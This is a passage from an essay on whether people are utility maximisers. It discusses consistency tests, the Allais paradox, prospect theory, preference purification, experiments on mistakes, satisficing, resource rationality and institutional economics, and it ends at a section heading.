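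GARP places few restrictions on what people want. A participant who put all her points in the first account every time would score a perfect 1, even in rounds where the second account offered more money at the same odds. Choi and colleagues tested for this by adding a mirror image of each participant's choices, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Someone who cares only about the sums and the odds should not mind which account is which. The average score fell to 0.733 with the mirror images included.

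### How often random choice would pass

To find out how hard their test was, Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. Of these, 78.1 per cent violated the axioms on the eight budgets that most of the students faced, and 94.7 per cent did on the eleven budgets of the last session. About 10 per cent of the real students violated the axioms, so the students weren't passing by luck.

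More rounds make the test harder to pass. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 passed, although the average score was 0.870. In the experiment reported in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, nobody passed, but the median subject had 59 violations, against about 4,568 for simulated random choosers. A pass-or-fail result alone would not have distinguished these subjects from the random choosers.

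The test is easier to pass when there are more goods. In simulations by Crawford and Tian, about 60 per cent of random choosers would have passed all 25 rounds of the Dutch experiment if it had used 20 accounts instead of two. With prices as dispersed as those in American grocery data, 99 per cent would have. A researcher can make the test harder by assuming that shoppers treat some groups of goods separately. With 24 goods and ten purchases, nearly every random chooser passes, but if the goods form six separate groups of four, at most 7 per cent do. But a real shopper might then fail only because the researcher grouped the goods wrongly.

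A consistency score can mislead even when it is well above what random choice would produce. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 22 choices like the Dutch ones to 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, and also scored two years of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases. The average scores were almost identical, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, and simulated random choosers rarely reached 0.9 on either.

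But a random chooser might spend everything on meat one month and everything on vegetables the next, which few people do. Chen and colleagues therefore also used a stricter comparison, shuffling each person's spending shares among that person's budgets. In the experiment, 77 per cent of people were significantly more consistent than their shuffled choices, compared with only 23 per cent in the supermarket. Most shoppers would have scored about as well if they had spent in their usual proportions but in a random order.

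### Whether the score belongs to the person

Choi and colleagues interpret their score as a measure of an ability that people carry from one kind of decision to another. The results for supermarket customers give little support to this, since their scores in the experiment had almost no correlation with their scores in the shop. In a second experiment, with 302 customers, the correlation between scores for risk and sharing choices was 0.41, and between scores for risk and food choices 0.31. The correlation between scores from different years in the same supermarket was below 0.2.

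In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) tested whether people get similar scores when they repeat a task. In a preregistered study, 148 people made 40 choices about sharing money with their best friend and later repeated them. The reliability of their scores was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on how the screen displayed the choices. A reliability of 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people. When Nitsch and colleagues split the Dutch participants' choices in half and compared the halves, they got a reliability of 0.50. They attribute the low figures mainly to how little people differ from one another, rather than to erratic measurement.

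These results weaken the evidence for a link with wealth less than one might expect, because random noise in a score usually hides a correlation rather than creating one. Noise also makes the missing correlation between laboratory and supermarket scores weaker evidence than it looks, since a supermarket score that barely predicts the next year's score could hardly predict anything else. But the low reliability does mean that 25 choices are too few to rank two individuals by their rationality.

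### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence against independence, the extra condition in expected utility theory, comes from a pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Leonard Savage gave a version in dollars in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). It can be run as a draw of one ticket from a hundred:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
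| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people choose gamble 1 over gamble 2, but gamble 4 over gamble 3. Savage did so himself when he first saw them. To see why no expected utility maximiser could, let nothing have a utility of 0, let $2,500,000 have a utility of 1, and call the utility of $500,000 h. Choosing gamble 1 over gamble 2 requires

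h > 0.10 + 0.89h, which means that 0.11h > 0.10.

Choosing gamble 4 over gamble 3 requires 0.10 > 0.11h. No value of h satisfies both inequalities. The two pairs of gambles differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. Within each pair, those tickets pay the same under either gamble, so by independence they should not affect the choice.

*Prospect Theory* (1979) reports a version with smaller, hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried on 72 people in Israel. In the first problem, 82 per cent preferred a certain 2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. For *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 problems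 with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They found that 94 per cent of the items replicated, though often with smaller effects.

### Mugs and bets

The Allais choices count only against independence. Two other experiments threaten the idea that people have a ranking at all.

For *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug each and asked at which prices they would sell it. They asked other students, without mugs, to choose between a mug and money at each of the same prices. Both groups faced the same outcomes, leaving with either a mug or the money. The median seller wanted $7.12 for the mug, but the median chooser valued it at $3.12. A typical student would therefore refuse to sell her mug for $5, but would take the $5 if she were offered a choice between it and a mug.

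Later work disputes how general this result is. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap* (2005) that the difference between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs disappeared when they gave people training, paid practice and anonymity. The earlier mug result may partly reflect how people understood an unusual pricing task.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found a starker conflict in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They paired safe bets with long shots of about the same average value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The 173 participants chose a bet from each pair and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell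 each bet. Of these participants, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Suppose one of them would sell the safe bet for $4 and the long shot for $6. If those prices are accurate, she likes the long shot as much as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and likes $4 as much as the safe bet. By transitivity she prefers the long shot, yet she chose the safe bet.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They suspected, among other things, that people had been careless because little was at stake. But 56 per cent of choices of the safe bet conflicted with the person's stated prices without incentives, and 70 per cent did with real money at stake. Among choices of the long shot, only 11 and 13 per cent conflicted, so the errors were not random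 slips equally common in both directions.

Most of these people probably don't have circular preferences. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced only about a tenth of reversals to intransitivity. More often people overpriced the long shot, perhaps because being asked for a dollar price drew their attention to the $16. This is still a problem for the standard model, in which choosing and pricing should reveal the same ranking.

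### A new function for the same maximiser

Behavioural economists have mostly responded by changing what people maximise. In prospect theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of their final wealth. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version has the value function

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The 2.25 means that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. They estimated these numbers from gambles, but we can apply them to the mugs. The median chooser likes gaining a mug as much as gaining $3.12, which has a value of 3.12^0.88, or 2.72. A seller would lose the mug, so she needs a gain worth 2.25 × 2.72, or 6.12, to make up for it. A gain of $7.84 has that value, which is close to the $7.12 sellers asked for.

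For the Allais choices, prospect theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight,

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

This gives w(0.33) = 0.334, w(0.34) = 0.339 and w(0.99) = 0.912. The drop from 1 to 0.912 reflects the large penalty people attach to losing certainty. In the Israeli version, 2,400 for certain has a value of 943. In the alternative gamble, 2,500 gets a weight of 0.334 and 2,400 gets a weight of 0.912 − 0.334 = 0.578, for a total value of 871. The theory therefore correctly predicts that people take the certain sum. In the second problem, the chance of 2,500 has a value of 327 and the chance of 2,400 has a value of 320, which also matches most people's choice.

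With Savage's amounts, though, the same parameters make gamble 2 worth about one and a half times the certain $500,000, so they wrongly predict that he would choose gamble 2. A more sharply curved value function would correct this. Preference reversals require a different change to the theory, because giving each bet a fixed value implies that people rank bets the same way whether they are choosing between them or pricing them. Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden made such a change in *Third-Generation Prospect Theory* (2008), where a person selling a bet takes the bet itself as her reference point.

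Quasi-hyperbolic discounting does something similar for time. In the form that David Laibson made popular in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), a person maximises

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …),

where u₀ is utility now, u₁ is utility one period later, δ is ordinary patience and β, which is below 1, shrinks everything that is not immediate. Let β be 0.7, let δ be 1 for periods as short as a day, and measure utility in pounds. Offered £100 today or £110 tomorrow, she compares 100 with 0.7 × 110 = 77 and takes the £100. Offered £100 in 30 days or £110 in 31, she compares 70 with 77 and decides to wait. When day 30 comes, she changes her mind.

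The agent maximises utility each day, but her utility function on Monday ranks Tuesday's options differently from her function on Tuesday. Laibson therefore models her as a series of selves playing a game against one another. This keeps the mathematics of maximisation but gives up the single agent with one ranking that textbooks describe. Prospect theory has a comparable gap, since it explains much more about the effects of a reference point than about where a person's reference point comes from.

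### Thousands of gambles

A theorist can always adjust a formula to fit a handful of famous problems. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues made this harder in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (2021) by collecting online choices for almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. They used neural networks to find the best utility function that expected utility theory allows, and the best value and weighting functions that prospect theory allows, without assuming particular curves. They then compared how well each theory predicted choices that the networks had not been trained on.

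Prospect theory predicted choices better than expected utility theory. Networks without its restrictions did better still, provided they had enough data. The most accurate networks let the value of a gamble depend on the other gamble in the pair. If people choose that way, they have no fixed ranking of gambles for a utility function to represent. Peterson and colleagues' final model is a compromise in which people switch between two utility functions and two weighting functions depending on the problem.

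"Context" here means only the other gamble on offer, not wording, mood or company. Inattention may also explain some of the effect. Thomas and colleagues, in *Modelling Dataset Bias in Machine-Learned Theories of Economic Decision-Making* (2024), found that the online participants often failed to favour a gamble that was better in every respect. When they added random noise to a network trained on laboratory choices, it predicted the online choices much better.

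Utility maximisation can be useful for prediction even when it is false of most people. Aguiar and Kashaev took Chronos-2, Amazon's general-purpose forecasting model, and trained it further on 50,000 simulated consumers whose purchases satisfied GARP. Its errors in predicting 15 choices by each of the 154 real people fell by 17 to 18 per cent, although only 20 of those people satisfied GARP. The baseline was the model before this training, so some of the gain may come from learning how prices and budgets work rather than about maximisation.

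### Rules that pass the test

Andreoni and Miller classify the 25 students who always equalised payoffs by a utility function equal to the smaller of the two payoffs. These students would have made the same choices if they had followed the rule "split it evenly" without ranking anything. When Nitsch and colleagues asked participants how they had decided, 43 per cent of those in the preregistered study described trying to share fairly.

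Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be consistent because they use a simple rule to cope with a complicated task, in which case their choices may not reveal their real ranking. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that even a worm can pass GARP and choose as if maximising utility, and that such consistency neither presupposes nor establishes reasoning. High scores are therefore much stronger evidence that a utility function fits people's choices than that a process of maximising produces them.

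Lotteries also leave out much of what the institutional and virtue-ethical accounts are about. The experimenter lists the options, states every outcome and its probability, and tells the subject when to decide. Nadia had to do all of that for herself when she found the wallet, and she went at once because she noticed a hospital card. To turn her evening into a choice between lotteries, an experimenter would have to print the appointment in the instructions, so every subject would know about it. The task is also deliberately unfamiliar, so it contains few of the cues that trigger everyday habits, and the subject has no job, friendship or reputation at stake. A subject's choices may show how she trades money against risk, but not whether she would have looked inside the wallet.

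## Treating departures as errors or as further constraints

An economist who wants to keep the model of people as maximisers can explain the laboratory results in two ways. She can say that people rank their options consistently but make mistakes when they act on that ranking. Or she can say that they do maximise, but that their constraints include the time and effort of thinking. The choice between these explanations affects what advice to give, because someone who makes mistakes could get more of what she wants with help, while someone who is saving effort may already be doing as well as she can.

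### The cafeteria

*Nudge* (2008), by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, popularised the idea that departures from utility maximisation are errors. In its best-known example, the director of a cafeteria knows that customers take more of whatever she displays most prominently. Something has to go at the front of the counter, so she cannot avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein think it is incoherent for her to try to give customers what they would choose on their own, because what they would choose depends on where she puts the food. They say she should make her customers better off, "as judged by themselves".

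The director then needs to know how a customer judges his own good when his choices do not reveal it. Thaler and Sunstein look to the decisions he would have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification, borrowing the term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. It means reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on if they had made no errors of reasoning. These preferences must not depend on context, because if a customer who reasoned perfectly would still want whichever food was at the front, she would not know which food to put there.

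Sometimes the reconstruction is easy. In some energy markets, rival suppliers sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, because an analyst can rank the tariffs by price without knowing the customers' tastes. A false belief can be just as easy to identify. If a gambler bets on black because he thinks it is due after five reds, an analyst can check his belief against the roulette wheel's past results. But the analyst has no similar way to rank cake against fruit.

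In 2001, the health economists Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a formula for harder cases. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. She fits prospect theory to his answers, removes the loss aversion and replaces the decision weights with the true probabilities. She then uses the expected utility function that remains to choose for him.

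We can apply this method to the Israeli version of the Allais choices, using the parameters from the last section. The certain 2,400 still has a value of 943, but the gamble beside it now has a value of 945. The method therefore reverses the choice of the large majority who took the certain sum, and leaves their choice in the other problem unchanged. When Savage corrected his own Allais choices, he kept the certain sum and changed the other choice. He asked himself whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. Both corrections produce a consistent ranking, and expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

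Infante and colleagues also doubt that there was an error of reasoning to correct. The experimenter told these people the probabilities. If she had told one of them that an outcome had a 1 per cent probability and then asked him how likely it was, he would surely have said 1 per cent.

### A perfect reasoner

They argue that purification treats a person as a rational agent with a complete and consistent ranking, inside a psychological shell that gives it poor information and carries out its decisions badly. They acknowledge that no economist believes this literally, but they think the method only makes sense if people are like this. They also think psychology gives no support for the inner rational agent.

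In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon than after lunch. Hunger explains the difference, because hungry people pay more attention to whatever would satisfy their hunger. Psychologists can therefore explain both choices, and calling one of them the worker's true preference adds nothing to the explanation.

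To test the idea of a hidden ranking, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who would pay slightly more for cake than for fruit if the cake were displayed more prominently, and slightly more for fruit if the fruit were. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he still has to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and however intelligent he is, he can't work that out unless there is a formula for it.

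Suppose SuperReasoner concludes that neither option is better, all things considered. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to the one at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it. So even a perfect reasoner's choices could depend on the display, and the same dependence in Joe's choices doesn't prove that he has made a mistake. If a rational agent must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and the director could not discover an invented ranking by studying Joe.

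This argument shows only that a hidden ranking may not exist. It works for pairs that people cannot rank by reasoning, like Thornley's Fabergé egg and wedding album. It also assumes that Joe has seen both foods. In a real cafeteria, some people take the cake because they haven't noticed the fruit, which a perfect reasoner would not do.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious kind of purification. They discard choices that someone made while unable to attend to the options or understand them, and rank two options only if the remaining choices agree. This would handle the customer who missed the fruit, but it gives no ranking for Joe, who saw both options.

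### Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that purification does not need an inner agent. His version of Joe cares about his health and appearance in general, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts about the actual man are enough to conclude that Joe would choose the fruit if he made no mistake.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but thinks life should have room for spontaneity. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had gone to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. His regrets depend on context just as his choices do. Asking him which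 mood represents his true self would not help, because his answer might depend on when we asked.

Hausman's argument is strongest for people whose regret is more one-sided. Even Infante and colleagues allow that a two-part model may suit a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit, but they object to extending it to ordinary inconsistencies.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2022) agrees that inner rational agents are implausible and looks for a definition of purified preferences that does without them. He uses John Broome's idea that a person is rational if her attitudes fit together, however she came by them. On his definition, a person's purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes fit together and were otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones.

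Beck applies this to Hausman's Joe. Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this means choosing fruit and that the choice is up to him, yet he intends to take the cake. He would become coherent by intending to take the fruit instead, or by giving up the intention to stay healthy. Each repair takes a single change, so the two are tied. Beck accepts that such ties may be frequent and breaks them with general knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health usually is. He can do this because he treats preferences as evidence of a person's welfare, not as what her welfare consists of.

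Beck's definition avoids the inner agent, but when the director uses the tiebreaker, she relies on her own knowledge of what is good for people, so Joe is no longer the only judge. Beck's coherent Joe is also an analyst's construct. It might show us what would benefit the real Joe, but it gives us no reason to think that a consistent ranking underlies what the real Joe does. The definition therefore does little to defend utility maximisation as an account of how people act.

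### Asking people whether they made a mistake

People who make inconsistent choices can also judge them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran an experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw simple rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who chooses black over grey and grey over white is given black when the options are black and white. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves.

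About 85 per cent of participants accepted each axiom, but only about 10 per cent accepted control rules that required the opposite. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier experimenters had used to provoke violations of the axioms. Finally, the computer showed them every conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict unresolved.

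Accepting an axiom did not make people noticeably more likely to follow it. But once they saw the conflicts, they often sided with the axiom:

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (choose the same when asked again) | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives (the best of three is also the better of two) | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
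| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence (swapping a shared part changes nothing) | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance (take the lottery with the better chances of more money) | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, people did both or made changes that left them inconsistent. When they resolved a conflict in only one of the two ways, they changed their choices 79 per cent of the time if the rule was an axiom and 36 per cent if it was a control rule, so they were not simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen.

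Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. People were reliably more likely to bring their choices into line with the axiom than with its opposite only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Few people had accepted the opposite of consistency, so there was little to compare for that axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck had already found no difference for independence in an online follow-up with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit the axiom and its opposite equally often, in 31 per cent of conflicts.

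Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Those who had broken the axiom after accepting it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent of violations of the opposite rule. This confirms the original result, though the effect is smaller. But 51 per cent of these people had accepted the opposite rule, so probably many of them weren't reading carefully.

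People themselves, then, regard many of their violations of transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives as mistakes. This helps the defender of maximisation, because without transitivity there is no ranking for a utility function to represent. But it doesn't show that people had a ranking before they corrected their choices. Someone who chose A over B, B over C and C over A can become consistent by changing any one of the three choices. Her revision shows that she wants a ranking, but she may have formed one only when she revised.

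The Allais choices, which violate independence, are harder to classify. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject the axiom, and cite experiments by Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse in which violations persisted after participants had read Savage's argument. But people may have other reasons for not revising a choice that conflicts with an axiom. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 90 per cent of participants accepted dominance, then left about half of their violations of it unrevised. Hardly anyone can want a lower chance of winning the larger sum, so they probably did not understand the conflict or were tired of revising. If so, people sometimes leave real mistakes uncorrected, and their refusal to correct the Allais choices doesn't prove that those choices express a considered preference.

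### Sure sums that look like lotteries

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) looked for mistakes without asking people to recognise them. Participants stated how much they valued lotteries, such as a 10 per cent chance of $25. They also valued what he calls mirrors, which are sure payments described in the same format. The mirror of that lottery pays 10 per cent of $25, so it is worth exactly $2.50.

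Participants valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They seemed to distort probabilities where there were none, and to be averse to losses where they could not lose anything. Those who did this with mirrors also tended to do it with lotteries. On this evidence, some of the behaviour prospect theory describes may come from the difficulty of combining numbers rather than from any attitude to risk.

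Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attribute the pattern to a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants answered at least one comprehension question wrong, and these participants violated dominance five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Among the other quarter, the median participant did not value mirrors like lotteries. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the pattern remains in this group's average.

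Both could be right if most of the group make no mistake and a minority make a large one. For example, if seven out of ten people value a mirror at $2.50 and the other three value it at $6, the median is $2.50 but the average is $3.55.

Anyone who prefers more money to less but values a sure $2.50 at $6 has made a mistake. It is less clear that she makes the same mistake about lotteries, because she could misread the mirrors and also dislike risk. Data Colada, a blog on which Simonsohn discussed the dispute, objects that Oprea does not explain how complexity leads to the predictions of prospect theory. Oprea denies that he wanted to replace the theory. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, he says the theory was always meant to describe behaviour, and that researchers have long been unsure what it describes.

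### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that people fall short of the maximising model because they lack the information and computing power it requires, not because they make mistakes. Instead they look at options as they come and take the first that is good enough, which Simon later called satisficing. A person's aspiration level determines what counts as good enough. It rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

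Suppose Omar is selling his bicycle. Buyers come one at a time, and each offers between £100 and £200, with every amount equally likely. Attracting each buyer costs him £2 in advertising. If he decides that £150 is good enough, he will on average need two buyers and sell for £175, which leaves him with £171 after advertising.

Omar could do slightly better. If someone has offered him £180, another buyer has one chance in five of beating that offer, by £10 on average. Seeing another buyer is therefore worth £2, which is also what it costs. The best rule is to take the first offer of at least £180, which leaves him with £180 on average after costs. If he held out for £195, he would need 20 buyers on average and end up with an average of £157.50.

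A maximiser who has to pay for each offer therefore also takes the first one that is good enough, so we might not be able to tell from Omar's sales alone which kind of seller he is. George Stigler brought this kind of search into mainstream economics in *The Economics of Information* (1961), where buyers look for lower prices until the expected saving from looking further no longer covers the cost.

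A maximiser works out his standard from the cost of advertising and the range of offers, so he would set it at £160 if advertising for each buyer cost £8. A satisficer might stay at £150 whatever the cost, and might lower his standard after three bad offers. A maximiser who knew the range would ignore those offers, because they would not help him predict the next one. If he did not know the range, he would learn from them and might also lower his standard. Changing the cost of searching is therefore a cleaner test than watching how people respond to bad offers.

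### Thinking as a cost

Searching one's own mind also takes time. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose judging a way of deciding by the expected utility of the choices it leads to, minus the utility it is expected to lose by using time and computation. A person is resource-rational if she uses the best method, by this standard, that her brain can carry out.

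Suppose Nadia is choosing between two restaurants, and an evening at the better one is worth £10 more to her. Each time she compares them by imagining an evening at each, she has a 70 per cent chance of favouring the better one. If she compares them several times, she chooses the one she favoured more often.

| Comparisons | Chance of choosing the better one | Expected gain | Net gain at 30p a comparison | Net gain at 50p a comparison |
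|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | £5.00 | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| 1 | 70% | £7.00 | £6.70 | £6.50 |
| 3 | 78.4% | £7.84 | £6.94 | £6.34 |
| 5 | 83.7% | £8.37 | £6.87 | £5.87 |

If each comparison costs her 30p worth of time, she should make three. If it costs 50p, she should make one and accept that she will choose the worse restaurant three times in ten. If she then faced the same choice another evening, she would choose differently 42 per cent of the time. An experimenter would call her inconsistent, although her method is the best available to her. Vul and colleagues made similar calculations in *One and Done?* (2014) and found that a person who makes many decisions may do best in the long run by taking very few mental samples for each.

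This account has the same weakness as the catch-all variable for surrounding conditions that Hodgson complained about. An economist who can set the cost of thinking after seeing what someone chose can excuse any lapse, so she has to measure or vary that cost independently. Lieder and colleagues did this in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018), which examines the tendency to stay too close to a first guess when estimating a number. As predicted, people moved less far from their first guess when time was more expensive, and further when errors were more expensive. The bias is therefore at least partly a response to costs, but the result doesn't show that people strike the best possible balance between time and error.

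### Deciding how long to think

Someone had to work out the table to find that three comparisons were best. Doing so would have taken Nadia longer than choosing the restaurant. She should first have asked whether the table was worth working out, but that question also takes time to answer, and so does deciding whether to ask it.

John Conlisk discusses this regress in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). An economist who stops at some level assumes that thinking at that level takes no time or effort, which is the assumption he was trying to avoid. But if he never stops, he has no usable model.

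Barton Lipman showed in *How to Decide How to Decide How to…* (1991) that, under certain conditions, one can treat the infinite series of decisions about how to decide as a single problem with a well-defined solution. This answers the worry that the idea is incoherent, but it doesn't explain how somebody choosing a restaurant would find the solution.

Another reply is that Nadia does not have to find it. Evolution may have given people good methods, or she may have learnt from experience to think longer about flats than about restaurants. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took a similar approach to machines in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), in which the designer looks for the best program the machine can run, and the machine just runs it.

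I think this reply succeeds, but it changes the defender's claim. Tonight Nadia follows a method that she has never compared with any other, so a maximising process is no longer the whole cause of her choice. Institutional economists would call such a method a habit. The reply is also more plausible for some decisions than for others. Nadia can try dozens of restaurants and gets quick feedback on them, but she will buy few houses in her life and may never learn what the alternatives would have been like.

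### Too many baskets

In the café, Nadia had only seven bundles to compare. In a shop with 60 items, if she could take at most one of each, she would have about a billion billion possible baskets. A computer that checked a billion baskets every second would take more than 36 years to check them all. With ten more items, the computer would take more than 37,000 years.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler proved in *The Complexity of the Consumer Problem* (2021) that choosing the best affordable basket is NP-hard when goods come in whole units. Roughly, no known method solves every case in a reasonable time when there are many goods, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) that psychologists should reject any theory that requires minds to solve such problems.

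Becker's point that people need not be conscious of maximising does not answer this, because an unconscious process would have to compare just as many baskets. A better answer is that the proof concerns the hardest cases. If Nadia could buy fractions of items, and the value of each did not depend on what else she bought, she could buy whatever gave her the most utility per pound until her money ran out.

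She could also settle for a basket that is nearly the best. For simple versions of the shopping problem, fast methods can get as close to the best basket as one likes. But Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij showed in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that for some of the probabilistic reasoning problems that psychologists think the brain solves, even finding a good approximation is intractable.

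Resource rationality avoids part of the difficulty because it considers only methods that a brain can carry out. But finding the best of those methods may itself be intractable. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska et al., 2018) shows that the same difficulty affects theories that say people have a set of simple rules well adapted to their surroundings. Evolution and learning could still have given people good methods, but there is no general reason to expect those methods to be the best. The claim that people do fairly well with limited means survives this objection, and it is close to Simon's original view.

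### More parameters

Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer, who think psychologists should look for the simple rules people actually use, raise a different complaint in *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010). Behavioural economists criticise the standard model as unrealistic, but then add parameters to its utility function and defend the result by saying that people choose as if they were maximising it. Someone who literally followed prospect theory would have to transform every amount and probability before multiplying and adding, which is more work than calculating expected utility. Infante and colleagues compare this complaint with their own, that purification preserves the standard theory by applying it to imaginary agents instead of real people.

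Gigerenzer's alternative for gambles is the priority heuristic, which he set out with Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig in 2006. When choosing between two gambles with no losses, a person first compares the worst outcomes. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, she takes the gamble whose worst outcome is better. Otherwise she compares the chances of the worst outcomes, and if these differ by at least ten percentage points, she takes the gamble where the worst outcome is less likely. If neither comparison decides the choice, she takes the gamble with the larger top prize.

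In the first problem of the Israeli version of the Allais choices, the worst outcome is 2,400 for one option and nothing for the other, so she takes the certain 2,400. In the second problem, both gambles can pay nothing, with chances of 67 and 66 per cent, so she compares the top prizes and takes the chance of 2,500. Most people made these choices, which the heuristic predicts without any utility function or decision weights.

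Berg and Gigerenzer are right that a model's fit to behaviour is not evidence that people follow the process it describes. But they understate how well the extra parameters can predict. The loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from gambles came close to predicting the price of a mug. A theory that only redescribed each new result could not have done this. Infante and colleagues, who criticise the idea of an inner rational agent, agree that adding terms to a utility function is often a sensible way to improve predictions. Economists can reuse existing theorems and measure how much each new term helps.

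Rules like the priority heuristic have to pass the same test, and researchers can look for the steps these rules describe. Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen did so in *Process Models Deserve Process Data* (2008) by hiding the amounts and probabilities of two gambles on a screen until participants uncovered them with a mouse. Participants often moved between an amount and its probability, as people would if they were weighing the two together. Someone following the priority heuristic would mostly have moved between the gambles to compare their worst outcomes.

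## The institutional account of habits and rules

Original institutional economists think that people normally act as Nadia does when she chooses a restaurant, by following a method they have never compared with any other. These economists want to know where such methods come from.

Veblen defined an institution as "settled habits of thought common to the generality of men". Hodgson (1998) explains in *The Approach of Institutional Economics* that Veblen and Commons took their view of human nature from psychologists and philosophers such as William James and Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought habits underlie belief and reasoning. Modern economists usually put reasoning first. If a man buys the same bread every week, they say he once chose it and now saves himself the trouble of choosing again. On Veblen's view, the man needed habits to make even the first choice.

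Institutionalists dominated American economics departments just after the First World War. They lost ground after 1930, partly because psychologists had abandoned the instinct theories that institutionalism relied on, and partly because other economists had turned to mathematics.

### Keeping to the right

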